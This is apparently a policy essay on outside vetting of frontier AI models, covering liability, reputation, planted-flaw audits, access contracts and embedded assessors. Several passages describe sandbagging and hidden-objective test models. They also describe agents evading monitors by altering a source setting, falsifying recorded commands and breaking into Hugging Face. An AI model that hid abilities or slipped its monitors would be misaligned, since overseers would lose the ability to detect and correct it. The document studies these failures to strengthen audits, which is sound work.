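3. The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the harm, whatever its client wants. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs fail this condition, because a developer can launch without their approval. A vetter also fails it if the developer can simply go to another.
4. The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect the problem at a reasonable cost. This depends on the danger. A vetter can check whether a developer verifies its customers' identities for relatively little money. Nobody yet knows how to establish that a model will never deceive its operators.

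Kraakman's third condition supports matching a vetter's liability to its power. A vetter that can block a launch should be liable for letting a dangerous model through, while one that can only advise should be liable for the accuracy of its advice, including any failure to report a weakness it found.

Too much liability can make vetting unprofitable even for careful vetters. Suppose a vetter makes a profit of $1 million on an examination but could owe $200 million if something goes wrong. The work loses money on average if the chance of having to pay exceeds 0.5 per cent. Careful vetters can't be sure of staying below that, because even thorough tests miss things and a jury that knows about the disaster may think the warning signs were obvious.

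Gatekeepers can quickly withdraw when they face new liability, as credit-rating agencies did in July 2010. The Dodd-Frank financial reform act exposed them to the same liability as other experts if companies quoted their ratings in offering documents, so the agencies refused to let companies quote them. The rules required a rating in the documents for many bonds backed by car loans and other debts, and that market was about to stall. The Securities and Exchange Commission waived the requirement within a day of the law's signing and later extended the waiver indefinitely.

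Far fewer organizations are qualified to vet frontier AI models than could rate bonds, so a vetting scheme could stop if two or three refused to take part. Small nonprofits are the most likely to refuse because they have the skills but not the money to survive a lawsuit. Large consulting firms could bear the risk more easily, though some also sell other services to developers.

A vetter that accepts the work may protect itself by failing every doubtful model, because it has to pay if it wrongly clears a model, while the losses from wrongly failing one fall on the developer and its customers. Where a failing verdict blocks a launch, developers need a quick appeal to a second examiner, and the sponsor should track how often each vetter's failing verdicts turn out to be unfounded.

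The law professor John Coffee proposed in 2004 that financial gatekeepers pay for their clients' frauds whether or not they were careless, up to a cap of perhaps ten times their highest recent annual income from the client. For a vetter that earned $3 million a year from a developer, the cap would be $30 million. A 3.3 per cent chance of having to pay that sum would, on average, cancel out a $1 million profit. Adding a due-diligence defence would reduce the vetter's exposure further. Either version would give the vetter more reason to be careful than the bill's immunity does, and insurance could cover a sum of that size.

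### Official immunity

The United States government can't be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims, but not those over decisions where officials had to use their judgement on a question of policy. It also excludes claims of misrepresentation, so a complaint that CAISI's clearance had misled somebody would fail.

In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the policy exception to aircraft certification. A fire in a Boeing 707's toilet had killed more than 120 people, and the victims' families argued that federal inspectors should have noticed that the waste bin violated fire rules. The inspectors had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work. The Court held that deciding how much to check was a policy choice, so the families could not sue.

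Four years later the Court allowed a claim over a polio vaccine that had paralysed a baby. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the test data that regulations required. Officials have no discretion to ignore a specific rule, so the exception did not protect them.

CAISI's testing is voluntary and follows no published rules that bind its staff, so a lawsuit over it is very unlikely to succeed. Congress could make a compulsory review more accountable by writing specific steps into the law, such as requiring officials to test a model with its safeguards removed before clearing it. Victims could then sue if officials skipped a step, but not merely because the test missed something.

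FINRA has a similar protection. Federal appeals courts have given it and the stock exchanges absolute immunity from suits for damages when they do regulatory work in the government's place. The immunity doesn't cover their ordinary business. In 2007 an appeals court let an investor sue FINRA's predecessor over advertisements that promoted WorldCom's shares.

The industry body that Hassabis proposes would have no such role during its voluntary phase, so a court would probably treat it like any other private vetter. It might gain immunity once Congress made its tests compulsory, which would reduce its exposure to lawsuits just as its mistakes began to matter more. Even then, promoting a seal of approval to the public might look more like advertising than regulation.

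Many states also shield insurers from liability for inspecting their clients' workplaces. They did so in response to cases such as one in 1964, when the highest court in Illinois upheld a verdict against an insurer whose engineers had carelessly inspected a builder's hoist that later fell. The states feared that insurers would otherwise stop inspecting. An insurer that vets a developer still has to pay claims under its policy.

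### Protection for evaluators who break the terms of service

Some evaluators risk legal trouble before any harm occurs. Developers' terms of service often forbid customers to bypass safeguards or request help with weapons, but safety testers need to try both. A developer could close the tester's account, sue for breach of contract or claim a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

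If the developer invites a vetter, their contract can give the vetter permission to test the model. Uninvited academics, journalists and back-checkers have no such contract, although they are the most likely to catch a vetter's mistakes. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and testing whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen may not count as security research.

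In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models, as long as the researchers act in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Protecting accounts matters as much as ruling out lawsuits, because closing an account ends the research immediately, while a lawsuit is only a possibility.

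But a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise or interpret "good faith" to suit itself. A law could set the conditions testers must meet, such as leaving other users' data alone, giving the developer time to repair a flaw and keeping dangerous outputs private. The FRONTIER Act guarantees access for licensed IVOs and compliance auditors but offers outside researchers no such protection.

### Exposure by arrangement

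The table applies American law to the factories' $200 million claim, except in the row on the British institute. In every row, the factories can also sue the developer for negligence, unless a state has given certified developers a defence.

| Who did the vetting | What the factories could claim from the vetter or sponsor | Main protection | What it still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Negligent inspection, if the attack is too small to count as a catastrophe | Near-total immunity for catastrophes | Damages for smaller disasters; its licence |
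| Annual compliance auditor | Negligent inspection | It checked whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the model was safe | Damages |
| Industry body, voluntary phase | Negligent inspection | None beyond the ordinary limits of negligence law | Damages, which its members may have to fund |
| Industry body with powers from Congress | Probably nothing | Immunity for regulatory work | Action by the agency that supervises it |
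| CAISI | Almost nothing | Federal immunity for policy choices and misrepresentation | Its budget and political support |
| Compulsory federal review | Negligence, if officials broke a specific rule | The same federal immunity | Damages that taxpayers would pay |
| UK AI Security Institute | Negligence, with little prospect of success | English courts' reluctance to make inspectors liable to strangers | Criticism from ministers and Parliament |
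| Donor-funded evaluator | Negligent inspection, even if it worked for nothing | Too little money to be worth suing | Everything it owns |
| Insurer | Payment of the developer's debt, up to the policy limit | The limit, and some states' laws on insurers' inspections | The full amount of the policy |

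## What the vetter's reputation is worth and how its work can be checked

Lawsuits aren't a threat to every vetter, so much of the case for outside vetting depends on the argument that a vetter should take care not to clear a dangerous model because it would lose its good name if it did.

### How a gatekeeper lends its name

*Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) sets out the standard theory of why investors believe an auditor. A company that wants their money has a strong incentive to make its accounts look better than they are. Its auditor has built a good reputation over decades with many clients, which lawyers call reputational capital, and lends it to the company by signing the accounts. If the accounts prove false, other clients leave, and the auditor loses far more than the one fee it was protecting. In 1990 Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, reasoned that it would be irrational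 for an accountant to join in a client's fraud.

The theory works only under certain conditions:

- People can see the vetter's mistakes.
- They blame the vetter for them, and not just the developer or bad luck.
- Whoever hires the vetter prefers a strict one.
- The vetter expects to stay in business long enough for its name to be worth more than a quick profit, but could still lose that business.

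Coffee doubts that auditing still meets these conditions. Investors never watch an audit, so they can't tell good work from mediocre. Managers, who in practice hire the auditor, may want a "deferential and perfunctory audit", and firms that know this will compete on price instead of quality. Where only a few firms can do the work, each only has to keep up with the others. In 2017 audit regulators found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected. That figure depends on how strict the regulators were and which audits they picked, but it suggests that concern for reputation doesn't prevent a lot of poor work. Coffee also points out, however, that clients still pay more for the four largest firms, so their names must be worth something.

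### Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had an unusually good reputation from the start. Its founder reputedly told a railway executive who wanted him to approve doubtful accounts that there was not enough money in Chicago to make him do it. The railway dismissed him and went bankrupt a few months later. By 2001 the firm was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and its clients included the energy company Enron.

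In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee attributed the failure at Enron to the growth of consulting. An auditor used to get less than 1 per cent of its revenue from any one client, but consulting gave it a much stronger reason to keep each one. In *Understanding Enron*, he adds that auditors who went along with managers' misbehaviour had less to fear from lawsuits in the 1990s.

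Enron's fees explain the conduct of the Andersen partners who ran its account better than they explain the conduct of the firm. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1 per cent of the firm's revenue, but those partners had built their careers on the account. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, kept objecting to Enron's methods, Enron asked Andersen to remove him from the account, and Andersen did. Anyone judging an AI vetter should therefore ask who signs its reports and whether that person's pay or promotion depends on the developer.

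On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days, and concluded that investors had lost confidence in its other audits. The fall was 2 per cent on average and 4 per cent for clients of the Houston office that had audited Enron (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value*, 2002). *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) offers another explanation. Oil prices dropped sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from its competitors' clients. Since a Houston office is likely to have many energy clients, the larger fall there is weak evidence that Andersen's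 reputation had suffered.

Andersen's collapse doesn't prove the theory either. The firm had survived bad audits of Waste Management and Sunbeam. After Enron, prosecutors indicted it for obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. A convicted firm could not audit listed companies, so Andersen surrendered its licences that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, when the firm had only about 200 employees left.

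Clients abandoned Andersen once the scandal was undeniable, but by then the bad audits were years old. Only an expert can recognise a poor audit, and an AI vetter could likewise do careless work for years without leaving evidence as obvious to everyone as Andersen's shredded documents.

### The rating agencies after 2008

The credit-rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage bonds that later defaulted in huge numbers, and it was publicly known which agencies had made the mistakes. Yet the three largest, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, still issued 96.5 per cent of American ratings at the end of 2012, down from 98.8 per cent at the end of 2007 (Carrier Management, 2013). In Britain they had about 92 per cent of the market in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

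Moody's, S&P and Fitch survived partly because they had all failed together. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* notes that Moody's and Fitch had almost the same record on mortgage securities as S&P, so an investor who had lost faith in one agency had no better one to turn to. Regulation also kept up demand, because it meant many borrowers needed a rating whether or not anybody trusted it. American bank rules had referred to bond grades since 1936, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to use ratings from these three agencies in its own rules.

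A law that required an IVO's report and licensed only three IVOs would protect them in the same way. Officials might then hesitate to revoke a licence, just as, according to Scholl, they have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Andersen's collapse therefore probably made its surviving competitors safer from the same punishment.

The mortgage bonds also exposed a weakness that more competition would not have fixed. Hunt, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, points out that an agency has no reputation to lose on a kind of product it has never rated. An inaccurate rating might damage its reputation for rating ordinary bonds, but if the new market is large enough, the agency still profits from entering it unprepared.

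Frontier AI keeps requiring new kinds of tests. A vetter with an excellent record of testing models for hacking ability has no record the first time it tests whether a model deceives its operators. Hunt proposes that a rating agency give up its profits on new products if its ratings turn out to be poor, unless it disclosed their low quality at the time. A similar rule for AI could make a vetter refund its fee if a test turned out to be poor, unless it had warned that the test was immature. That would encourage honest warnings, but the refund would be small compared with the harm a poor test could allow, and for the rarest dangers, people might never find out that the test was poor.

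### The vetter's name in the developer's hands

A developer that names its vetter can get credit for more checking than the vetter did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, mentioned tests by the group that became METR. Some people believed that METR had audited GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* denies this. The tests of both models were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that they would influence the decision to release. With GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further and never had the version released to the public.

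OpenAI's system card had disclosed the limits on the GPT-4 tests, so the misunderstanding arose without a false statement by the developer. Such a misunderstanding can also harm the vetter. If GPT-4 had caused a disaster, people might have blamed METR for an audit it never carried out.

METR now often states its role more precisely. It specifies in the title of an October 2026 review that it reviewed only one section of Anthropic's risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR (2026) calls its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol independent, but begins with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Someone who saw only "independent" in a news report would assume METR had more freedom than it did.

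System cards sometimes leave other vetters anonymous, which removes their reputational incentive completely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object in *Frontier AI Auditing* that anonymity makes it hard for anyone to follow up with the evaluators. A sponsor can prevent both problems by requiring the developer to name every vetter and letting each vetter correct public descriptions of its work.

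### What each sponsor stands to lose

A nonprofit's reputation brings it both money and access, but donors who worry about AI want a strict evaluator, while the developers who grant access may prefer a lenient one. METR's reputation has become valuable. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Missing a serious flaw could now do it a lot of harm. But a nonprofit also has to show its donors progress. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) told supporters that deeper access had allowed a statement about risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. That explanation is plausible, though a careful donor would check which caveats had been dropped and why.

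The members of an industry body share one reputation. Brundage and colleagues cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, which made customers distrust many companies for years. If a body has six developers and one gets a dangerous model approved, that developer keeps all the profit from launching early, while the other five suffer much of the damage to the shared reputation. Each member would therefore want strict tests for the others and lenient ones for itself, as in a mutual insurer.

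When a government agency clears a model from a company on good terms with the president, people may suspect favouritism even if the tests were sound. Blocking a critic's model looks just as bad, and the agency can't easily rebut either suspicion if it keeps the results secret. An agency rarely closes because people distrust it, so a bad reputation may do its officials very little harm unless Congress or ministers act on it.

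Large accounting and consulting firms have the most business to lose. Accenture, whose staff test safeguards inside Anthropic, was Andersen's consulting arm until the two separated in 2000, so it escaped Andersen's collapse. A scandal over AI vetting could alarm its clients in other industries. But vetting may be a small part of such a firm's revenue, and its managers may value it mainly as a way to meet potential consulting clients. Coffee describes the same danger in the four biggest accounting firms, which earn about 70 per cent of their revenue outside auditing. The evidence he cites is mixed, though. A 2017 study found that audit firms with more consulting revenue did worse audits before Congress restricted consulting for audit clients in 2002, but found no significant link afterwards.

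An insurer's reputation depends more on whether it pays claims than on how well it inspects models. If it approves a dangerous model and then pays the resulting claims promptly, its other customers may think no worse of it.

### Finding mistakes before anyone is harmed

Reputation would work better if sponsors could expose a vetter's mistakes without waiting for a disaster. The back-checks that improved audits in Gujarat exposed mistakes by repeating measurements. With an AI model, a second vetter can also help estimate how much both vetters missed, using capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

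Suppose vetter A finds 12 weaknesses in a model's safeguards, vetter B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's 12, so its 10 are probably about half of all the weaknesses, and the total is about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

total ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The estimate assumes that the two vetters search independently. If both run the same popular tests, they will find the same easy weaknesses, and the formula will underestimate how many remain undiscovered. The rating agencies made the same mistakes on mortgage bonds, which shows that two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. A sponsor should therefore choose a second vetter that uses different methods, even if a more similar one is easier to hire.

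Published track records would let sponsors compare vetters over time. Coffee wants the audit regulator to grade auditors publicly on a compulsory curve, so that it can't rate them all as good. Coffee also wants holders of perhaps 10 per cent of a company's shares to be able to propose a replacement auditor. A curve suits AI less well, because with three vetters one would always come last, even if all three were good. Grades against a fixed standard would give sponsors more information. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

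Later incidents also provide a check on a vetter's work. Catastrophes are too rare to build a track record, so vetters could predict more common events, such as whether outsiders will get past a particular safeguard within 90 days of release. A simple way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the safeguard failed and 0 if it held. Lower scores are better. If the safeguard failed, a vetter that had put the chance at 10 per cent would score 0.81, and one that had put it at 70 per cent would score 0.09. Ten predictions about each of three models a year would produce 30 scores. The sponsor would have to record any repairs made after the report, because otherwise a vetter whose warning led to a repair would look like a bad forecaster.

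Someone also has to investigate serious incidents, preferably someone other than the vetter whose work is in question. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by late August OpenAI had enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to explain how its models had broken into Hugging Face. If METR had missed a warning sign in June, its own staff would have had to decide whether to report it.

### Tests with planted flaws

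The most direct way for a sponsor to test whether a vetter finds flaws is to plant some and count how many it finds. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describes a blind experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even when this made its answers worse for users. One supposed bias of the graders was toward recipes containing chocolate, so the model learned to add chocolate even to recipes it didn't suit. Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it.

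Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. One model and four teams are too few to show how often vetters would succeed in general, but the result suggests that such a test measures a vetter's access as well as its skill.

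*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a harder experiment with a much worse result. The experiment tested whether examiners could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests.

1. One team trained five models. Two of them performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as double negatives, meant to arouse suspicion.
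2. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly, because it missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three honest models.
3. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train copies of the models further. This time it classified two correctly, still fewer than a coin toss would get on average.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so the examiners could undo sandbagging more reliably than they could prove it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a newer technique, also based on a little extra training, that brings out planted behaviours even when the examiner doesn't know what triggers them, though so far only in controlled settings.

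Planting flaws is becoming easier because researchers can reuse each other's models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could name ten suspected behaviours. Its list included the right one in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

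### Setting the pass mark

Suppose a sponsor plants ten flaws, each in a separate model, and a vetter must find at least six. If the vetter finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k flaws the vetter finds. The last column of the table shows a longer test with the same 60 per cent pass mark.

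| Chance of finding each flaw | Passes with 6 of 10 | Passes with 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.5% |

Ten flaws are enough to tell a good vetter from a bad one, but not to judge a middling one. Preparing them also takes time. Taylor's team spent 32 person-hours per model in its first attempt. At that rate, ten models would occupy four people for two weeks, so a sponsor might run the test once a year instead of before every release.

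The way the sponsor plants the flaws also affects who passes. In one group of models tested by Sheshadri and colleagues, the models had learned their behaviours from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The researchers' agent, with its best tool, found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in that group. It would pass a ten-flaw test drawn from the group more than 99 per cent of the time, but only about 58 per cent of the time if the sponsor drew the flaws at random from all 56 models. A sponsor could therefore make its vetters look better just by choosing easy flaws.

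The test also needs clean models, because a vetter that called every model dangerous would be credited with finding all ten flaws. Suppose the sponsor adds ten clean models and allows two false accusations. A vetter that wrongly accuses each clean model with probability 0.1 has a 93 per cent chance of staying within that limit, compared with about 1 per cent for a vetter that does so with probability 0.6.

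The tests also need to be secret, because a vetter that knows it is being tested will probably work harder than usual. Coffee recounts that American prosecutors indicted several executives of the accounting firm KPMG for allegedly bribing officials to learn which of its audits the regulator would inspect. To measure a vetter's ordinary work, the sponsor would have to mix the altered models in with real assignments, and the developer would have to help and keep the test secret.

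Even well-run tests with planted flaws have limits. The flaws come from people's ideas of what might go wrong, so a high score is weak evidence that a vetter would find dangers nobody has imagined. Taylor and colleagues warn that flaws put in by direct training may be harder to detect than accidental ones, but that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model with goals of its own. Most of these experiments also used open models weaker than the current frontier. And a vetter that finds every planted flaw for its sponsor might still describe a real one mildly to a developer whose business it wants. Only a comparison of the vetter's private notes with its final report would show whether it fully reports the problems it finds.

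A similar test would be cheaper for compliance audits. With the developer's consent, a sponsor could remove a required approval from a set of records, or insert a log entry that contradicts the official account, and see whether the auditor notices.

### Signs of perfunctory work

Most readers of a vetting report will never run such a test, but they can look for signs of carelessness in the documents. Several such signs are a good reason to ask for a second examination, though any one of them may have an innocent explanation.

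| Sign | Where a reader could see it |
|---|---|
| The vetter tested an earlier version than the one released, or doesn't say which version it tested | The vetter's report, compared with the developer's system card |
| The vetter got the model only days before launch | The dates in the report or the contract |
| The tests are the same as last time, although the model has new abilities | The methods section, compared with the vetter's previous report |
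| The report mentions no refused requests, failed tests or open questions | The section on limitations |
| The main conclusions rest on the developer's own statements | The report's list of evidence |
| The vetter accepted the developer's explanation of an odd result without testing it | The vetter's working papers, if the sponsor can demand them |
| The developer claims a broader examination than the vetter describes, or doesn't name the vetter | The launch announcement and system card, compared with the report |

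## What the vetter may see, and what it may publish

Vetting can look careless because the vetter's contract was bad. A vetter that tested an early version of a model, or had only four days with it, may have asked for a later version or more time and been refused. The contracts are usually private, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public gets to read. A vetter has the most bargaining power before it starts work, while it can still decline the job.

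### Terms to settle in advance

The table lists what a careful vetter should ask for and what a developer can fairly want in return. Many entries follow advice in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

| Term | What the vetter should ask for | What the developer can fairly want |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version due for release, and notice of later changes | Freedom to make small repairs during the tests |
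| Safeguards | One copy with the safeguards and one without | Tight control over who uses the unprotected copy |
| Reasoning text | The full text, not a summary | No copies outside the test environment |
| Internals and training records | Versions saved during training, training tasks and logs | Samples instead of whole collections |
| Staff | Private interviews with people the vetter chooses | Limits on unrelated subjects |
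| Computing budget | Enough free use to run long tests and repeat them | A ceiling that the vetter can ask to raise |
| Time | A minimum number of working days with the final version | A planned end date |
| Security | Rules that leave room for unplanned questions | Company laptops, logged access and background checks |
| Notes and results | Records that a sponsor can inspect later | Safe storage, perhaps with a neutral third party |
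| Redaction | A short list of permitted reasons, and the right to say that text is missing | A look at the report before publication |
| Delay | A latest publication date | Time to repair a flaw before anyone describes it |
| Ending the contract | The right to say publicly why the work stopped | Power to cut off access after a security breach |

Testing a copy without safeguards shows what a criminal could do after getting past them. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

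A model's reasoning text can reveal an intention that its answer hides. Charnock and colleagues cite METR research in which automated monitors caught an average of 80 per cent of the behaviour they were meant to detect with access to a model's reasoning, and 52 per cent without it. The advantage may not last, because OpenAI has found that its Astra model controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 did.

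Versions saved during training matter because a problem can become hidden before release. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which it wrote about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A model may also learn to scheme without writing down its plans, in which case an earlier version would reveal plans that the released version does not.

The amount of material matters too. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of its tasks, and a vetter examines n records of tasks chosen at random, then:

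chance of seeing the behaviour at least once = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a vetter who reads 1,000 records has just under a 10 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Reading about 30,000 records raises the chance to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the vetter recognises the behaviour and that the records are a random sample. If the developer chooses them, even 30,000 records may contain no examples of the behaviour.

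If security rules keep all of a vetter's notes on the developer's laptops, a sponsor that wants to check the report a year later has to ask the developer for them. Storing the notes with a neutral third party would solve this, but developers have reason to hesitate, because a court could order the notes handed over. Charnock and colleagues point out that an American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as 80 incidents of lost control. A vetter's notes on such incidents would be useful evidence. A contract can require the vetter to warn the developer of a court's demand and to ask for confidential treatment, but it should not let the developer destroy the notes.

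### Four levels of assurance

A report can describe a model as "independently assessed" whether the vetter relied on a questionnaire or searched the company's logs. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can claim | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Findings mainly about a particular system, provided the company's information is right | The best existing practice |
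| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement of the risks across the company | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access to systems and internal processes | A judgement of the company that takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check for deception by the company itself | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

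They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. For information too sensitive to hand over, they suggest showing it to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary would save time, but the auditor would depend on the AI system's judgement about what to leave out.

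OpenAI's figures illustrate the weakness of an audit that relies on what a company provides. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' activity. But Charnock and colleagues explain that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor could have repeated the 0.1 per cent figure in good faith, but would have needed to see which tests were in the missed activity to learn whether the omission was dangerous.

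A single grade can also hide uneven work, since a vetter may study a model's hacking ability closely and barely look at biology. A sponsor should therefore ask for a separate level for each danger. It should also ask how long the findings will remain valid, because Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the model or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days. They want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

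### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access as employees who do similar work. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents.

The system monitored only activity it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid most of the monitoring by changing one setting that identified the source of its activity. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left agents' helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed that bug within a day.

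Outsiders learned of these findings slowly. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff. In May it published more detail in a wider study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), for which four developers provided their most capable internal models. METR stated at the start of the study that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. This helps readers a good deal, but they have to trust METR that it is true.

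The terms were stricter at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site. The researchers found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose in the summary what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

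Charnock and colleagues use these pilots to recommend how a developer should run such assessments:

- **Scope:** Assessors examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended.
- **Evidence:** They test live systems, question staff and read internal records, so that they can check each source against the others.
- **Length:** They stay permanently, because internal systems change too fast for an occasional visit.
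- **Timing:** A serious incident or major change sets off a closer investigation.
- **Terms:** The developer grants requests for access unless it can give a specific reason to refuse.
- **Publication:** Assessors report in detail at least every three months and keep editorial control.
- **Escalation:** A named senior employee answers for the company's response, and unresolved problems go to the board or a similar body.

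The proposal would be more useful for addressing accidents inside a company than for deciding whether to release one model. According to the same paper, testing a finished model before release usually requires only a remote connection. A sponsor of pre-release vetting might therefore use embedded assessors to check the company's safeguards and records, and outside specialists to test the model itself. The specialists would be cheaper and could still test it thoroughly if they had enough time and a copy of the model without safeguards.

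Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part. But most published reports would then be favourable, since developers would have most reason to block unfavourable ones. The paper's final recommendation rightly leaves the clause out.

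### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

Two METR employees investigated the Hugging Face break-in with a researcher from Redwood. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

OpenAI first offered the reviewers two days on site, then agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. In that time they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries to analyze, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers, wrote that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

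The reviewers estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 per cent of the agents' activity. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands differ from what the agents had done. The reviewers could not question the model involved or directly inspect the infrastructure data that might have filled the gaps.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from an agreed description of its scope and terms. The reviewers explained how much the redactions mattered and described the limits of their access. Mother Jones fairly concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". But a vetter that had seen only OpenAI's summary could not have discovered that the transcripts were unreliable.

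### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The agreements that followed differ a great deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
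| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their reasoning text, and selected tests |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for security, secrecy or technical reasons | Anything beyond the agreed material, unless OpenAI approves a request |
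| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; redactions of confidential information | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Objecting to redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |

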